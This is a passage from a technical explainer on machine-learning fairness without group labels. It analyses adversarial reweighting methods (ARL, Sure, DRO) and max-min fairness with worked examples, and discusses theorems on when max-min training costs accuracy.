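λ_i = 1 + n × f_i / (f_1 + … + f_n).

Dividing by the sum stops the adversary from raising the loss without limit by inflating every weight. Adding 1 keeps every example in training, however low its f is.

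If four examples have f = 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, which sum to 1, their weights are 1.4, 1.4, 1.8 and 3.4. The last example counts about 2.4 times as much as either of the first two, although its f is six times as large.

The added 1 also changes what ARL aims for. Write p_i for f_i divided by the sum of all the f values. The mean weighted loss is then

(1/n) × (λ_1ℓ_1 + … + λ_nℓ_n) = (1/n) × (ℓ_1 + … + ℓ_n) + (p_1ℓ_1 + … + p_nℓ_n).

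The first term on the right is the ordinary mean loss. The p_i are never negative and add up to one, so the second term is also a mean loss, with weights that the adversary chooses. If the four examples have losses of 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 1.2, the ordinary mean is 0.5, the adversary's weighted mean is 0.84, and the objective is 1.34.

ARL's objective gives equal weight to average loss and a worst-case loss, so it is milder than pure max-min fairness and can lead to a different choice of classifier. If the adversary can put all its weight on the worst group, and error rates serve as losses, the 95/75 classifier from the earlier example scores 32.0 (7.0% overall plus 25% for the worst group) and the 88/80 classifier scores 32.8 (12.8% plus 20%). Lower scores are better, so ARL selects the 95/75 classifier, even though the 88/80 classifier is better under max-min fairness.

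ARL also improved overall AUC on two of Lahoti and colleagues' three datasets. They say this is because the objective minimises the largest loss, but the objective also contains the ordinary mean loss, which is at least as plausible a reason.

The blend still allows some examples to count much more than others. If the adversary selects exactly a tenth of the data and gives the rest an f near zero, the selected examples have a weight of 11 and the others a weight of 1. On the Adult census data, the learned weights were less extreme and clustered near 1 and near 4. The adversary gave high weights to misclassified people, as intended, but also to everyone who earned more than $50,000 (about 23% of the data), even those the learner had classified correctly.

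Part of what ARL does on Adult is therefore to make up for the rarity of one label, which can help a group in which that label is especially rare. When Lahoti and colleagues altered the training data so that only 10% of women were high earners, ARL assigned high-earning women a much higher average weight than other women, and the difference shrank as the share of high earners rose. Adversaries given people's sex and race but not the true label generally did worse than those also given the label, because they had to weight a group's positive and negative examples equally.

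### Can the adversary find the groups?

ARL can help a group only if the adversary can pick out the region where that group's errors lie. Lahoti and colleagues express this through computational identifiability. A group is computationally identifiable, relative to a family of yes-or-no functions of features and label, if one of those functions returns "yes" for exactly the group's members. Whether a group qualifies depends on the family as well as the data. A linear adversary can only split the data with a flat boundary, while a deep network can draw much finer regions but may fit outliers.

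The paper illustrates this with orange and green points on a plane. Within each colour, a straight line can separate positive from negative labels, but the single line that best fits both colours makes most of its errors on green points. Those errors are near the bottom of the plane and have positive labels, so an adversary can find them by position and label without seeing colour. Randomly scattered wrong labels would not cluster in a region like this.

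Lahoti and colleagues tested whether real groups are identifiable by training a linear model to predict race and sex from the other features and the label. They used Adult, the LSAC records of law students, and the COMPAS records of criminal defendants. They concluded that the groups in Adult and LSAC are identifiable and those in COMPAS less so, which is consistent with ARL's better results on Adult and LSAC.

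Those accuracies mean little unless compared with the largest group's share of the data, because always guessing that group gives an accuracy equal to its share. *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextial coherent risk measures* (2026) reports Adult's racial make-up as 85% White, 10% Black and 5% other.

Lahoti and colleagues report results only for White and Black people, about 89% of whom are White. The table also gives approximate shares for the other cases, again counting only White and Black people for race.

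| Dataset and attribute | Accuracy of the linear model | Approximate share of the largest group |
|---|---|---|
| Adult, race | 90% | 89% |
| Adult, sex | 84% | 67% |
| LSAC, race | 94% | 93% |
| LSAC, sex | 58% | 56% |
| COMPAS, race | 61% | 60% |
| COMPAS, sex | 78% | 81% |

Predictions of group membership clearly beat a constant guess only for sex in the Adult data. Race looks much more identifiable in Adult and LSAC than in COMPAS, mainly because Adult and LSAC are overwhelmingly White. The conference's meta-reviewer for the paper by Lahoti and colleagues called it critically important to explain why race is not identifiable in COMPAS. But the group shares suggest that race is hardly identifiable in any of the three datasets when predictions are compared with a constant guess.

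The features may still carry information about race. When one group makes up 90% of the data, a model can rank people by their probability of being Black much better than chance and still be most accurate when it predicts "Black" for no one. ARL also only needs to find a region where many of a group's members are misclassified, not the whole group. But the test gives weak support to the claim that ARL works by finding protected groups, and the high weights on all of Adult's high earners suggest a simpler mechanism.

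### Sure: upweighting only significant errors

Chakrabarti argues that ARL's adversary can miss some subgroups because of the shape of the regions it identifies. The adversary is trained to separate high-loss examples from the rest all at once, usually with a single flat boundary, but the pattern of errors differs between datasets and shifts as the learner improves.

He tested this on simulated data with 2,500 majority points, a fifth of them mislabelled, and several subgroups of 200 points that followed different rules. ARL did best with two subgroups placed so that one line could separate both from most of the majority. With four subgroups around the majority, no such line exists, and ARL often did worse. A deeper adversary could learn a more complicated boundary but might fit outliers.

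His alternative, Sure (Significant Unfairness Risk Elimination), looks for one box at a time, such as "under 25 and male". After every few passes through the data, it works as follows:

1. Divide each feature's range into bins.
2. For each bin, subtract the share of all correctly classified examples that fall in it from the share of all misclassified examples that do.
3. Keep the bins where the difference is at least two standard errors above zero, and merge the worst one with any neighbours that also pass.
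4. Choose the feature with the greatest total difference, keep only the examples inside its interval, and search the remaining features in the same way.
5. Raise the weights of everyone in the resulting box, including people the classifier already gets right.

Suppose the classifier is right about 3,000 people and wrong about 300. One bin contains 39 of the errors (13%) and 210 of the correct predictions (7%). The difference of 6 points is more than two standard errors (4 points), so the bin passes. A bin with 33 errors (11%) and 270 correct predictions (9%) fails, because chance could easily produce a difference of 2 points. If no bin passes, the weights stay as they are.

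In the simulation with four subgroups, 91% of the misclassified points in Sure's boxes belonged to a single subgroup, so the search mostly worked as intended. Sure also had higher worst-group accuracy than ARL on Adult, LSAC and COMPAS. However, Chakrabarti left race, sex and age among the input features without marking which ones were sensitive, and on COMPAS, Sure built some of its boxes directly from age and sex. This shows that Sure can find a disadvantaged group when the features that define it are among the inputs, which is easier than finding one through other features.

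The significance test can also produce false positives because it is repeated many times. COMPAS has 452 features in this experiment, so even with two bins per feature there are about 900 tests, and about 20 would pass by chance if the errors had no pattern. Chakrabarti notes that one can raise the threshold as the number of features grows, but he keeps it at two standard errors for simplicity.

In Sure's published pseudocode, each example's weight starts at one divided by the number of examples. The update then averages that weight with 1 if the example is inside the box and with 0 if it is outside. Read literally, this gives a box holding 100 of 1,000 examples about 99% of the total weight. ARL prevents such an extreme imbalance by adding 1 to every weight. Wang and colleagues point out a more basic limitation, that Sure cannot guarantee fairness for any specific demographic group.

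### Newer adversaries

*Fairness without Demographics through Learning Graph of Gradients* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) keeps ARL's learner and adversary, but the adversary no longer weights each example in isolation. The method computes a gradient for each example from the learner's last layer, which is the learner's internal representation of the person multiplied by the size of its error. It links each example to the few others with the most similar gradients, and the adversary uses the whole neighbourhood to set the example's weight. A mislabelled example therefore can't get an enormous weight if its neighbours are ordinary.

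They argue that these gradients reveal group membership better than features do, because they also reflect how wrong the model is. But their proof covers features and error as a pair, and multiplying the two can lose information. Their experiments suggest that the smoothing matters more. On a set of insurance claims, worst-group AUC was 48.9% for ARL and 50.3% for the full method, which is hardly better than guessing. Removing the gradients lowered the full method's score to 50.0%, while removing the graph lowered it to 49.3%.

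Luo and colleagues also drop ARL's added 1 and rescale the weights to average 1. This removes the ordinary mean loss from the objective and brings it closer to a pure worst case. *STaR-DRO* (2026), which works with known groups, instead never lets a group fall below its normal influence. Its adversary keeps a weight for each group, but only the part above an equal share adds emphasis in training. With four groups, an equal share is 0.25, so a group with a weight of 0.4 counts for more than usual, while a group with a weight of 0.2 keeps its normal influence.

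*Demographic-Agnostic Fairness without Harm* (2025) aims to train separate classifiers for different parts of the population without using sensitive attributes, rather than reweighting the data for one shared classifier.

### Choosing settings without labels

Each of these methods has settings that affect which people it protects, such as α, η, the form of the adversary or the size of Sure's bins. A developer without group labels can't choose them by checking worst-group performance. Lahoti and colleagues tuned ARL for overall AUC and reported results for DRO tuned both by its original procedure and for overall AUC. Chakrabarti carried over the settings that had worked best for ARL on his simulated data. Settings chosen in either way may be far from the best for the hidden groups, and comparisons between methods partly reflect how the settings were chosen.

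Training without labels can still be a reasonable option. Northeastern University's summary of *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes* reports that classifiers trained without protected attributes may perform about as well as those trained with them. But confirming this for a particular system requires measuring its performance by group, and Lahoti and colleagues list the difficulty of doing so as a limitation of their own method. The exception in US credit rules lets lenders collect group labels when they need them to test for compliance.

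## Why can a max-min objective be too strict?

Chai, Jang and Wang (2022), in *Fairness without Demographics through Knowledge Distillation*, argue that max-min fairness "could be too strict" for two reasons. Raising the worst-served group's utility does not necessarily reduce the differences between groups. Max-min fairness also "tends to require similar utility over all groups", which they expect to lower accuracy significantly.

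The two reasons would conflict if both referred to the same measure, since groups with similar utility can't differ much in utility. They are compatible only because Chai and colleagues measure differences between groups by demographic parity and equalized odds, and equal accuracy guarantees neither. In their experiments, they record overall accuracy and these two gaps but not worst-group accuracy, so their results can't show whether accuracy improved for the worst-off group when DRO and ARL lowered overall accuracy.

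Only the second reason would explain a loss of accuracy. Chai and colleagues state it without proof, and the 2025 survey by Wang and colleagues repeats it. The survey adds that having too many groups can make performance much worse, and both claims are partly right.

### When max-min training equalises losses

Lahoti and colleagues' starting point for ARL is a game between a learner and an adversary that sets the group weights. The adversary does best by weighting only the groups with the largest loss, so when neither player can gain by changing strategy, every group with a positive weight has the same loss. A group with zero weight may have a lower loss.

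Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020) reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*. A classifier is Pareto-efficient if no available alternative helps one group without hurting another. They prove that if a Pareto-efficient classifier has equal losses for all groups, it is also the max-min solution. If no such classifier exists, any classifier with equal losses is at least as bad for every group as the max-min solution. With only two groups, among Pareto-efficient classifiers, the one with the lowest worst-group loss also has the smallest gap in loss. Max-min training then moves the losses towards equality only as long as the worse-off group gains from it.

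Max-min fairness does not require a model to be similarly accurate for every group. On the Adult census data, Martinez and colleagues trained logistic regression for average loss and got an accuracy of 92.3% for women and 80.5% for men. Their max-min version of the same model scored 91.9% and 81.0%, which narrowed the gap from 11.8 points to 10.9. A neural network trained with the max-min objective left a gap of 10.8 points.

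### The price of the last few points

Max-min training can still be expensive. Consider a model with one shared setting, t, between 0 and 1. Group A makes up 80% of the population and does best at t = 0, while group B does best at t = 1. Their error rates are

error of A = 0.05 + 0.30t²

error of B = 0.30 + 0.20(1 − t)².

Average-loss training, with the error rate as the loss, gives t = 0.14. Max-min training gives t = 0.92, where the two error rates are equal. The table also shows a value of t between these two.

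| Setting | Error in A | Error in B | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| t = 0.14 (average loss) | 5.6% | 44.7% | 13.4% |
| t = 0.70 | 19.7% | 31.8% | 22.1% |
| t = 0.92 (max-min) | 30.1% | 30.1% | 30.1% |

Moving from 0.14 to 0.70 lowers B's error by 12.9 points and raises A's by 14.1. Many people might accept that trade to help a group with a 45% error rate. Going from 0.70 to 0.92 lowers B's error by only another 1.7 points and raises A's by another 10.4. For every thousand people, this second step prevents about three errors in B and adds about 84 in A.

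The tradeoff gets worse because B's error hardly changes near B's best setting, while A's error rises faster the further the model moves from A's best setting. Lowering B's error by one more point raises A's error by about a quarter of a point at t = 0.14, but would raise it by about 16 points at t = 0.92. The weights that produce the max-min solution are 0.94 for B and 0.06 for A, even though A has four times as many people.

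Chai and colleagues' explanation fits this example, since the groups do end up equal. But suppose B is harder to predict, so that its error is 0.40 + 0.20(1 − t)². Max-min training then goes to t = 1, where A has zero weight and is worse off than before. The groups end up unequal, with errors of 35% for A and 40% for B. Max-min training therefore loses accuracy because it ignores A's losses as long as A remains better off than B, not because it requires equality.

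A supporter of max-min fairness can reply that the worse-served group has the stronger claim to any improvement, however small. This argument is more convincing when B's error is 45% and A's is 6% than at t = 0.70, where the groups are much closer and B has little left to gain. The numbers are invented, and the results on Adult show that the trade-off can be much milder. But the loss of accuracy in this example comes from the objective itself, because the formulas give the true error rates and more data would not change the choice of t = 0.92.

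### One group that is hard to predict

Some groups have a higher irreducible error than others, meaning the error that remains even with the best possible classifier on the given features. Max-min training still includes this error when comparing groups to find the worst off.

Martinez and colleagues separate the two parts of a group's loss for a classifier with unlimited data and no restriction on its form. They do this for cross-entropy and for the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the actual outcome. For a Pareto-efficient classifier, the Brier score in group a is

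irreducible loss of a + mean squared distance between a's own best prediction and the shared prediction.

The shared prediction is a weighted average of the groups' own best predictions. For each record, a group counts for more if it has a higher weight or if the record is more common in that group.

Suppose all applicants have the same record, and 90% of group A and 60% of group B would repay a loan. The irreducible losses are 0.18 for A and 0.48 for B. If A again makes up 80% of applicants, average-loss training predicts an 84% chance of repayment, and the losses are 0.19 for A and 0.60 for B. Max-min training predicts 60%, which is B's own rate. B's loss falls to its minimum of 0.48, and A's rises to 0.36. Although A's loss almost doubles, it is still lower than B's, so it has no influence on the prediction.

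Whether this affects accuracy depends on the decision threshold. With a threshold of 50%, the lender approves everyone under either prediction, and accuracy stays at 90% for A and 60% for B. With a threshold of 70%, max-min training makes the lender refuse everyone it would otherwise have approved, including the 90% of group A who would have repaid. If the best prediction for a given record is the same in every group, the second part of the loss disappears, which removes the conflict.

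Han, Banerjee and Sun (2026) argue more broadly in *Maximin Relative Improvement* that the losses of different groups are not comparable if the features predict outcomes much better in one group than in another. A loss of 0.40 may be the best possible result for one group and well short of the best for another, but max-min training treats the two alike. They propose comparing the share of the possible improvement that each group receives.

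To see how common such differences are, they predicted the logarithm of full-time employees' income from 2018 US census survey data. They divided workers by sex or by race in each of the 50 states and used one of four features at a time, which gave 400 cases. For each group, they measured how much the best linear model for that group improved on a constant prediction. The two groups' improvements were within about 25% of each other in only 27% of cases, and differed by more than a factor of two in 26%. In North Dakota, age improved predictions about ten times as much for non-white workers as for white workers.

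Models with one feature probably exaggerate these differences, since a second feature can make up for the weakness of the first. The figures also describe how much a group could gain, not how much error would remain. They support Han and colleagues' point that the same reduction in loss can mean different things for different groups, but they don't show how often a hard-to-predict group causes max-min training to lose a lot of accuracy. Better features could solve the problem, but more data of the same kind would not, because the problem comes partly from the objective itself.

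### When almost any set of people counts as a group

The survey's warning about an excessive number of groups needs a correction. *Blind Pareto Fairness and Subgroup Robustness* (Martinez, Bertran and colleagues, 2021) studies the same setting as DRO, in which the classifier must protect every set of people above a minimum size. The paper proves that the number of groups then does not affect the lowest achievable worst-group loss, provided that the population is large enough to contain that many groups of the minimum size. The worst possible group always consists of the people with the highest losses, so the worst-group loss depends on how small a group may be.

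Below a critical size, the best solution is a uniform classifier, which gives each label the same probability for everyone. Martinez and colleagues prove this for cross-entropy and the Brier score. With two labels, the critical size is twice the irreducible error:

critical share = 2 × average of the smaller of P(yes | record) and P(no | record).

Suppose the best possible classifier is wrong about 150 people in a population of 1,000. The adversary can select those 150 and match them with 150 people who have the same kinds of records but the opposite labels. Among these 300 people, every kind of record has as many positive labels as negative ones, so the features provide no information about the label. No classifier can have a cross-entropy below 0.69 on this set. A classifier that gives everyone a probability of 50% has a loss of 0.69 on every set, so it is the max-min solution even though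 it ignores the features.

The argument works only if the adversary can select people by their labels as well as their features. If the adversary could use only features, a flexible enough classifier could make the best prediction for each record separately, so there would be no conflict between groups. For instance, a long list of groups defined by postcode and age need not cause any loss if both are among the features, though it still can if the model is too simple to fit all the groups.

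On the Adult dataset, Martinez and colleagues put the critical size at about 30%. They trained DRO for several minimum sizes and measured accuracy by drawing each prediction at random from the classifier's probabilities, so a uniform classifier would score 50%. With a minimum size of 40%, DRO was 80.2% accurate for white people and 88.0% accurate for black people. With a minimum size of 15%, accuracy fell to 55.5% and 57.0%, so lowering the minimum size to protect smaller groups left the classifier barely better than a uniform one for black people, an actual minority.

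The makeup of the highest-loss group also fits the theory. High earners make up about 24% of the Adult data but 51% of the worst 15% found by the paper's own method, Blind Pareto Fairness. That group was split almost evenly between the two labels, as in the example of 300 people.

Some of DRO's loss of accuracy was avoidable even at this minimum size. DRO gives no weight to people whose loss is below its threshold, so its predictions for them may be worse than necessary. Blind Pareto Fairness keeps a small weight on every example. Its worst-case losses were similar to DRO's, and with a minimum size of 15% it was 62.3% accurate for white people and 67.5% accurate for black people.

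ARL avoids a collapse mainly because its usual adversary is a simple linear model. When Martinez and colleagues gave the adversary a much larger network and access to the learner's internal features, ARL's results moved close to those of a uniform classifier on most of the datasets.

Wang and colleagues, who did not write the survey, found the same collapse in 2024 while testing their method, VFair. They treated the labels 0 and 1 as numbers to predict and measured the mean squared error. Predicting 0.5 for everyone gives an error of 0.25.

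| Dataset | Training | Overall squared error | Squared error of the worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law School | Average loss | 0.129 | 0.198 |
| Law School | DRO | 0.249 | 0.250 |
| COMPAS | Average loss | 0.231 | 0.245 |
| COMPAS | DRO | 0.250 | 0.251 |

DRO made the groups nearly equal by making all of them worse off, which is called levelling down. The worst group's error on Law School rose from 0.198 to 0.250, even though Wang and colleagues had used the real groups to set DRO's minimum size. DRO could do less damage on COMPAS, because the error under average-loss training was already close to 0.25.

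These results are evidence against max-min fairness for all sufficiently large groups, but not against max-min fairness for groups defined by sex and race. When the groups are known, a max-min solution can't have a higher worst-group training loss than the average-loss model, because that model is one of the available options. Chai and colleagues blur this distinction when they say that DRO strictly follows the max-min formulation, since DRO protects many more groups than the ones they test. The DRO objective itself causes the collapse, which would happen even with unlimited data.

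### Wrong labels

A weighting adversary puts more weight where losses are high, and a good classifier has a high loss on a mislabelled example. To test the effect of mislabelled examples, Lahoti and colleagues flipped a randomly chosen share of the training labels in the Adult dataset, trained DRO and ARL on the altered data, and measured the AUC for women on a test set with the original labels. They repeated this ten times for each share.

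DRO's minimum group size was 20%. As long as fewer than 20% of the labels were wrong, DRO and ARL performed almost equally well. Above 20%, DRO's AUC dropped substantially. Wrong labels reduced the performance of both methods, but ARL's fell less because a simple adversary has difficulty identifying errors that are scattered at random.

The paper attributes the drop to that minimum size. Once a fifth of the labels are wrong, the adversary can build a large enough set entirely from mislabelled examples. A classifier that has learned the true pattern disagrees with nearly all of those labels, so DRO pushes it away from that pattern.

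This is plausible, but Lahoti and colleagues tried only one minimum size, so their experiment doesn't show whether changing it would move the drop. The constant in DRO's formula also protects sets much smaller than the stated minimum, which suggests that the damage could begin earlier. The two 20% figures may match partly by coincidence.

Random label errors also raise the critical size for a collapse. If the irreducible error is 15% and someone flips a random fifth of the labels, the best classifier will disagree with 29% of the recorded labels: 12% from the original errors that remain and 17% from correct predictions that now count as wrong. The critical size rises from 30% to 58%, so protecting a group of half the population would already require a uniform classifier.

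Knowing the groups removes much of this danger if labels are wrong equally often in each group, because the adversary can no longer select individual examples. It does not help if one group's labels are wrong more often. Suppose a classifier's true error rate is 10% in both groups, but a random 20% of the labels in group B are wrong. The measured error in B is then 26%, and the adversary moves weight to B even though the classifier is equally accurate in both groups. Martinez and colleagues explicitly assume in *Minimax Pareto Fairness* that the labels are trustworthy.

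Wrong labels are an estimation problem, since the max-min objective may be reasonable for the true labels, but more data with the same errors won't fix it. A developer would need to correct the labels or limit the influence of suspicious examples.

### Small groups

Even with correct labels, a developer can only estimate each group's loss from a sample. If the true error rate is 30%, an estimate from 10,000 people is typically off by about half a percentage point, and one from 100 people by about 4.6 points. Max-min training can give a small group almost all the weight, so errors in its estimated loss can affect the model much more than they would in average-loss training, which gives the group little weight.

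The largest of several noisy estimates tends to be too high. Suppose ten groups of 100 people each have a true error rate of 30%. The highest measured error rate will be about 37% on average, just by chance. The adversary then gives extra weight to an unlucky group, and the classifier fits peculiarities of that group's sample that won't recur in new data.

Uneven weights also reduce the amount of useful data. In the example with the shared setting t, the max-min weights gave B 94% of the total weight, although B made up only 20% of the population. With these weights, a sample of 1,000 people carries about as much information as 225 equally weighted examples. The classifier for all 1,000 people depends mostly on the 200 in group B, which makes its errors less predictable for A as well.

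Han and colleagues prove a guarantee for their own criterion that depends on the least reliable group estimate. Under standard conditions, the possible shortfall shrinks in proportion to the inverse square root of the smallest group's sample size. Halving it therefore takes four times as many people from that group, and extra data from the other groups doesn't improve this part of the bound. The guarantee concerns relative improvement rather than the largest loss, but it depends on the smallest group for the same reason. It does not cover networks with enough parameters to fit all the training data, where Han and colleagues say the usual guarantees no longer hold.

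This cause is purely an estimation problem, and a developer can often recognise it by comparing training and test results. If the worst group has a low loss on the training data and a high loss on new data, the model has probably overfitted, and more examples from that group should help. If the loss is high on both, the group may be hard to predict, or improving its results further may raise the other groups' losses too much.

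## Does theory say that a loss of accuracy is unavoidable?

No theorem shows that max-min fairness always reduces accuracy. Max-min training can't reach a lower overall loss than average-loss training with the same data, loss function and model class, because average-loss training minimizes overall loss by definition. But the two can reach the same overall loss, and several papers prove when they do. Most of the theorems that prove an unavoidable loss of accuracy are about parity.

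### The frontier of group errors

Take two groups, A and B, and plot every classifier that a designer could train as a point, with A's error rate on the horizontal axis and B's on the vertical axis. The points fill a region. Its lower-left edge is the Pareto frontier, where lowering one group's error means raising the other's. Simple geometry locates three solutions:

- Average loss: slide a straight line towards the origin until it only just touches the region. The line's slope depends on the groups' shares of the population.
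- Max-min: grow a square outwards from the origin until it first touches the region.
- Equal error: move out from the origin along the diagonal until you reach the region.

If the square's corner touches first, both groups have the same error, and the max-min and equal-error solutions are the same classifier. If its top edge touches first, B already has the lowest error that the model class allows but is still worse off than A, so equality requires raising A's error.

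*Algorithm Design* (2021) calls a problem group-balanced if the best classifier for A and the best classifier for B lie on opposite sides of the diagonal, and group-skewed if they lie on the same side. The earlier example with the shared setting t is group-balanced, and its variant with a harder-to-predict group B is group-skewed.

Some economists use a broader frontier that also counts a smaller gap between the groups' errors as an improvement. In *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025) include a model if no other model improves at least one of three quantities (each group's error and the gap between them) without worsening another. According to *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (2024), utilitarian, Rawlsian and egalitarian preferences are all consistent with this ordering. The broader frontier is the same as the Pareto frontier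 in a balanced problem, but in a skewed one it has an extra stretch where the gap narrows and neither group gains, so max-min fairness gives no reason to move along it.

Theory also limits how much max-min training can reduce overall accuracy. The max-min model's overall loss is at most its largest group loss, which is at most the largest group loss of the average-loss model. So if average-loss training gives the 95/75 classifier from the earlier example, max-min training can't push overall accuracy below 75%, down from 93%. This guarantee is weak, but it can't be improved much in general. If the model class contains only a 95/75 classifier and a 75.1/75.1 classifier, max-min training picks the second, and overall accuracy falls from 93% to 75.1%.

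The two methods tie when the line and the square touch the region at the same point. Martinez and colleagues show that, under convexity conditions, every point on the Pareto frontier minimises some weighted average of the group losses. Average-loss training uses the population shares as weights, which may also be the weights that give the max-min solution. The frontier may also have a sharp corner, where lines of many slopes touch the same point. In the extreme case, one classifier is the best available for both groups, and the weights make no difference.

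*Algorithm Design* shows that this extreme case arises when the inputs include the group label and the designer may use any function of them. The broader frontier is then a straight line segment along which only the better-served group's error rises.

### When average-loss training is already max-min fair

Singh, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023), in *When do Minimax-fair Learning and Empirical Risk Minimization Coincide?*, prove a similar result for restricted model classes and actual training data. They need two conditions:

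- Recoverable groups: for each group, the model class contains a function that outputs 1 for every member and 0 for everyone else. This holds automatically if the group label is one of the features.
- An expressive class: if f, g and h are in the class, so is the combination h(x)f(x) + (1 − h(x))g(x). When h picks out a group, the combination uses f for that group's members and g for everyone else.

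Under these conditions, average-loss training gives every group the lowest training loss any model in the class can give it, so it also achieves the lowest possible worst-group loss.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose average-loss training produces a decision tree with errors of 10% for men and 25% for women, while another tree in the class has an error of 20% for women. A new tree can split on sex first, then send men to the original tree and women to the other one. The new tree is also in the class and has a lower overall error, so the original tree can't have had the lowest.

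Decision trees of unlimited depth and random forests built from them satisfy the second condition. Singh and colleagues also include neural networks because they are flexible approximators. Logistic regression doesn't satisfy it, because with sex as a feature, it can raise or lower every woman's score by a fixed amount, but it can't weight income differently for women and men. A fixed limit on tree depth also breaks the condition, because the extra split can make the new tree too deep.

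The recoverability condition excludes groups that depend on the true label, such as the "women who would repay" in Shah and colleagues' Rawls classifier. It also excludes overlapping groups, although a designer can replace them with their intersections, such as Black women and Asian men.

The guarantee is much weaker if the groups are only partly recoverable. Suppose some function in the class identifies 80% of a group's members and never includes an outsider. Average-loss training then does at least as well on those 80% as the group's own best model, but the guarantee doesn't cover the other 20%, so the trained model may still do badly on the group as a whole. Never including an outsider is also a demanding requirement.

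The features need not identify a record's group if they already contain everything the group label could reveal about the outcome. Training a flexible enough model on average loss then gives the best prediction for each set of features, and that prediction is the same in every group. Lending data may not meet this condition. Fallah and colleagues cite evidence that credit scores are a noisier signal of default for historically underserved groups, so the same score can indicate different default risks in different groups.

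Under the conditions of Singh and colleagues' theorem, max-min fairness doesn't reduce accuracy, because average-loss training already achieves it. The worst-off group may still have a high error, but no model in the class could reduce it. An algorithm that minimizes only the largest group loss could even do worse than average-loss training, since it might return a model with needlessly high loss on the better-served groups.

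Singh and colleagues tested this on 36 combinations of a dataset and a grouping, with the group label among the features. They compared average-loss training with MinimaxFair, Diana and colleagues' algorithm, for five types of model. In their statistical tests, they started from the assumption that the methods differ in worst-group accuracy by at least one percentage point, the smallest difference they treated as meaningful, and looked for evidence against it.

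For each of the five model types, Singh and colleagues could reject the hypothesis that average-loss training was worse by a point or more on held-out data. One of the five was logistic regression, which the theorem does not cover. They could not show for any type that the two methods were within a point of each other, because average-loss training might have been better by more than that. Some of the neural networks trained with MinimaxFair had very low accuracy on training data, and they suspect that the algorithm has trouble with non-convex losses. The comparison therefore tests the MinimaxFair algorithm as well as the max-min objective.

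The results for log-loss, which is more sensitive than accuracy, fit the theorem better. Logistic regression and trees of depth 8 don't meet the second condition, and for both, average-loss training could have been noticeably worse than MinimaxFair on held-out data.

These tests probably overstate the certainty of the results because they treat all 36 combinations as independent. By my count of the datasets listed, 24 of the combinations come from one US census survey, and each sample from that survey appears twice, once with people grouped by sex and once by race. The tests also compare averages, so a large loss for the worst-off group on one dataset could go unnoticed.

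### DRO and the error rate

Methods that handle missing group labels can end up close to average-loss training for a different reason. *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* (Hu, Niu and colleagues, 2016) studies DRO with a loss of 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer. Every error then has the same loss, so the adversary does best by raising the weight of all errors equally, and the worst-case loss depends only on the number of errors. As long as the worst-case loss is below 1, DRO ranks classifiers in the same order as overall accuracy.

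Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *Boosted CVaR Classification*, give a simple formula for an adversary that may pick any share α of the data:

worst-case error = the smaller of 1 and (overall error / α).

With α at 20%, classifiers with overall errors of 5% and 10% have worst-case errors of 25% and 50%. Every classifier that is wrong at least 20% of the time has a worst-case error of 100%. No classifier therefore has a lower worst-case error than the most accurate one.

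Random mixtures of models are an exception. Zhai and colleagues describe five models that are each 90% accurate, no two of which are wrong about the same person. Used alone, each model is wrong about everyone in its worst tenth of the data. If a system instead picks one of the five at random for each prediction, average accuracy is still 90%, but the risk is spread over half the population and nobody faces more than a 20% chance of an error.

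Actual training uses smoother losses such as cross-entropy, and Hu and colleagues prove two further results for these losses. With unlimited data and no restriction on the model, DRO has a solution that gives each record the same label as the most accurate classifier does. Its probabilities can still differ from that classifier's, and in the collapse described earlier they all become 50%, so the model favors neither label. With limited data and a restricted model, DRO behaves like average-loss training with a steeper loss, which makes DRO more sensitive to outliers.

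Hu and colleagues attribute these results to the adversary's freedom to weight each example separately, and show that the results no longer hold if everyone in a group must have the same weight. They compared both kinds of adversary on linear models, using the true labels as the groups (on Adult, high earners and everyone else). The table gives the overall error and the error under the worst group weights within a set limit.

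| Dataset and measure | Average loss | DRO, individual weights | DRO, group weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, overall | 15.3% | 15.4% | 18.7% |
| Adult, worst weights | 30.4% | 30.4% | 19.1% |
| Blood, overall | 22.4% | 26.7% | 33.4% |
| Blood, worst weights | 62.3% | 53.5% | 36.7% |
| Phishing, overall | 6.1% | 6.4% | 6.0% |
| Phishing, worst weights | 7.6% | 8.2% | 6.5% |

On Adult, individual weights had almost no effect, while group weights protected the worse-served group but lowered overall accuracy by 3.4 points. The loss was 11 points on Blood and zero on Phishing. These results don't conflict with Singh and colleagues' theorem, because a classifier can't recover groups that depend on the true label.

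### Networks that fit their training data

Even when the groups are known, weights can lose their effect. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) studies all methods that repeatedly assign weights to examples and reduce the weighted loss, including fixed group weights, DRO and group DRO.

The argument is easiest to follow for a linear model with squared loss and more parameters than training examples. Suppose a model has two parameters, both starting at 0, and one training example with inputs (1, 1) and label 2. Infinitely many parameter settings fit this example, including (2, 0) and (0, 2). But each training step moves both parameters by the same amount, so if training fits the example, it ends with both parameters at 1. The example's weight in the loss affects only how fast training gets there.

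The same holds for many examples if none of their inputs is a linear combination of the others. Each training step adds multiples of the training inputs to the parameters, and only one setting of the parameters reachable in this way fits every example, so any weighting that brings the training loss to zero must end there. Zhai and colleagues tested this on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Average-loss training, fixed weights and group DRO all converged to the same parameters.

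They extend the result to very wide neural networks with squared loss, provided that each training example's weight converges to a positive value. The difference between the network's outputs under reweighting and under average-loss training shrinks as the network gets wider. A penalty on large parameters helps only if it is strong enough to keep the network from fitting the training data. If the training loss falls below a small number ε even with the penalty, the two methods' outputs differ by at most an amount proportional to √ε.

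The proof for log-loss without a penalty covers linear models but not wide networks. It also assumes very long training, so it doesn't rule out gains from stopping early. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge such gains on some easy tasks, but cite other studies in which reweighting didn't significantly improve results on real applications, even with early stopping.

This tie is less reassuring than the one in Singh and colleagues' theorem, where no available model could serve the worst-off group better. Here, max-min training loses no accuracy because reweighting doesn't change the model, which may still do badly on new data from the worst-off group, as in Sagawa and colleagues' experiment with celebrity photographs. Zhai and colleagues suggest changing the loss function so that the weights affect the result again, or starting from a better pretrained model.

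### Parity can rule out a perfect predictor

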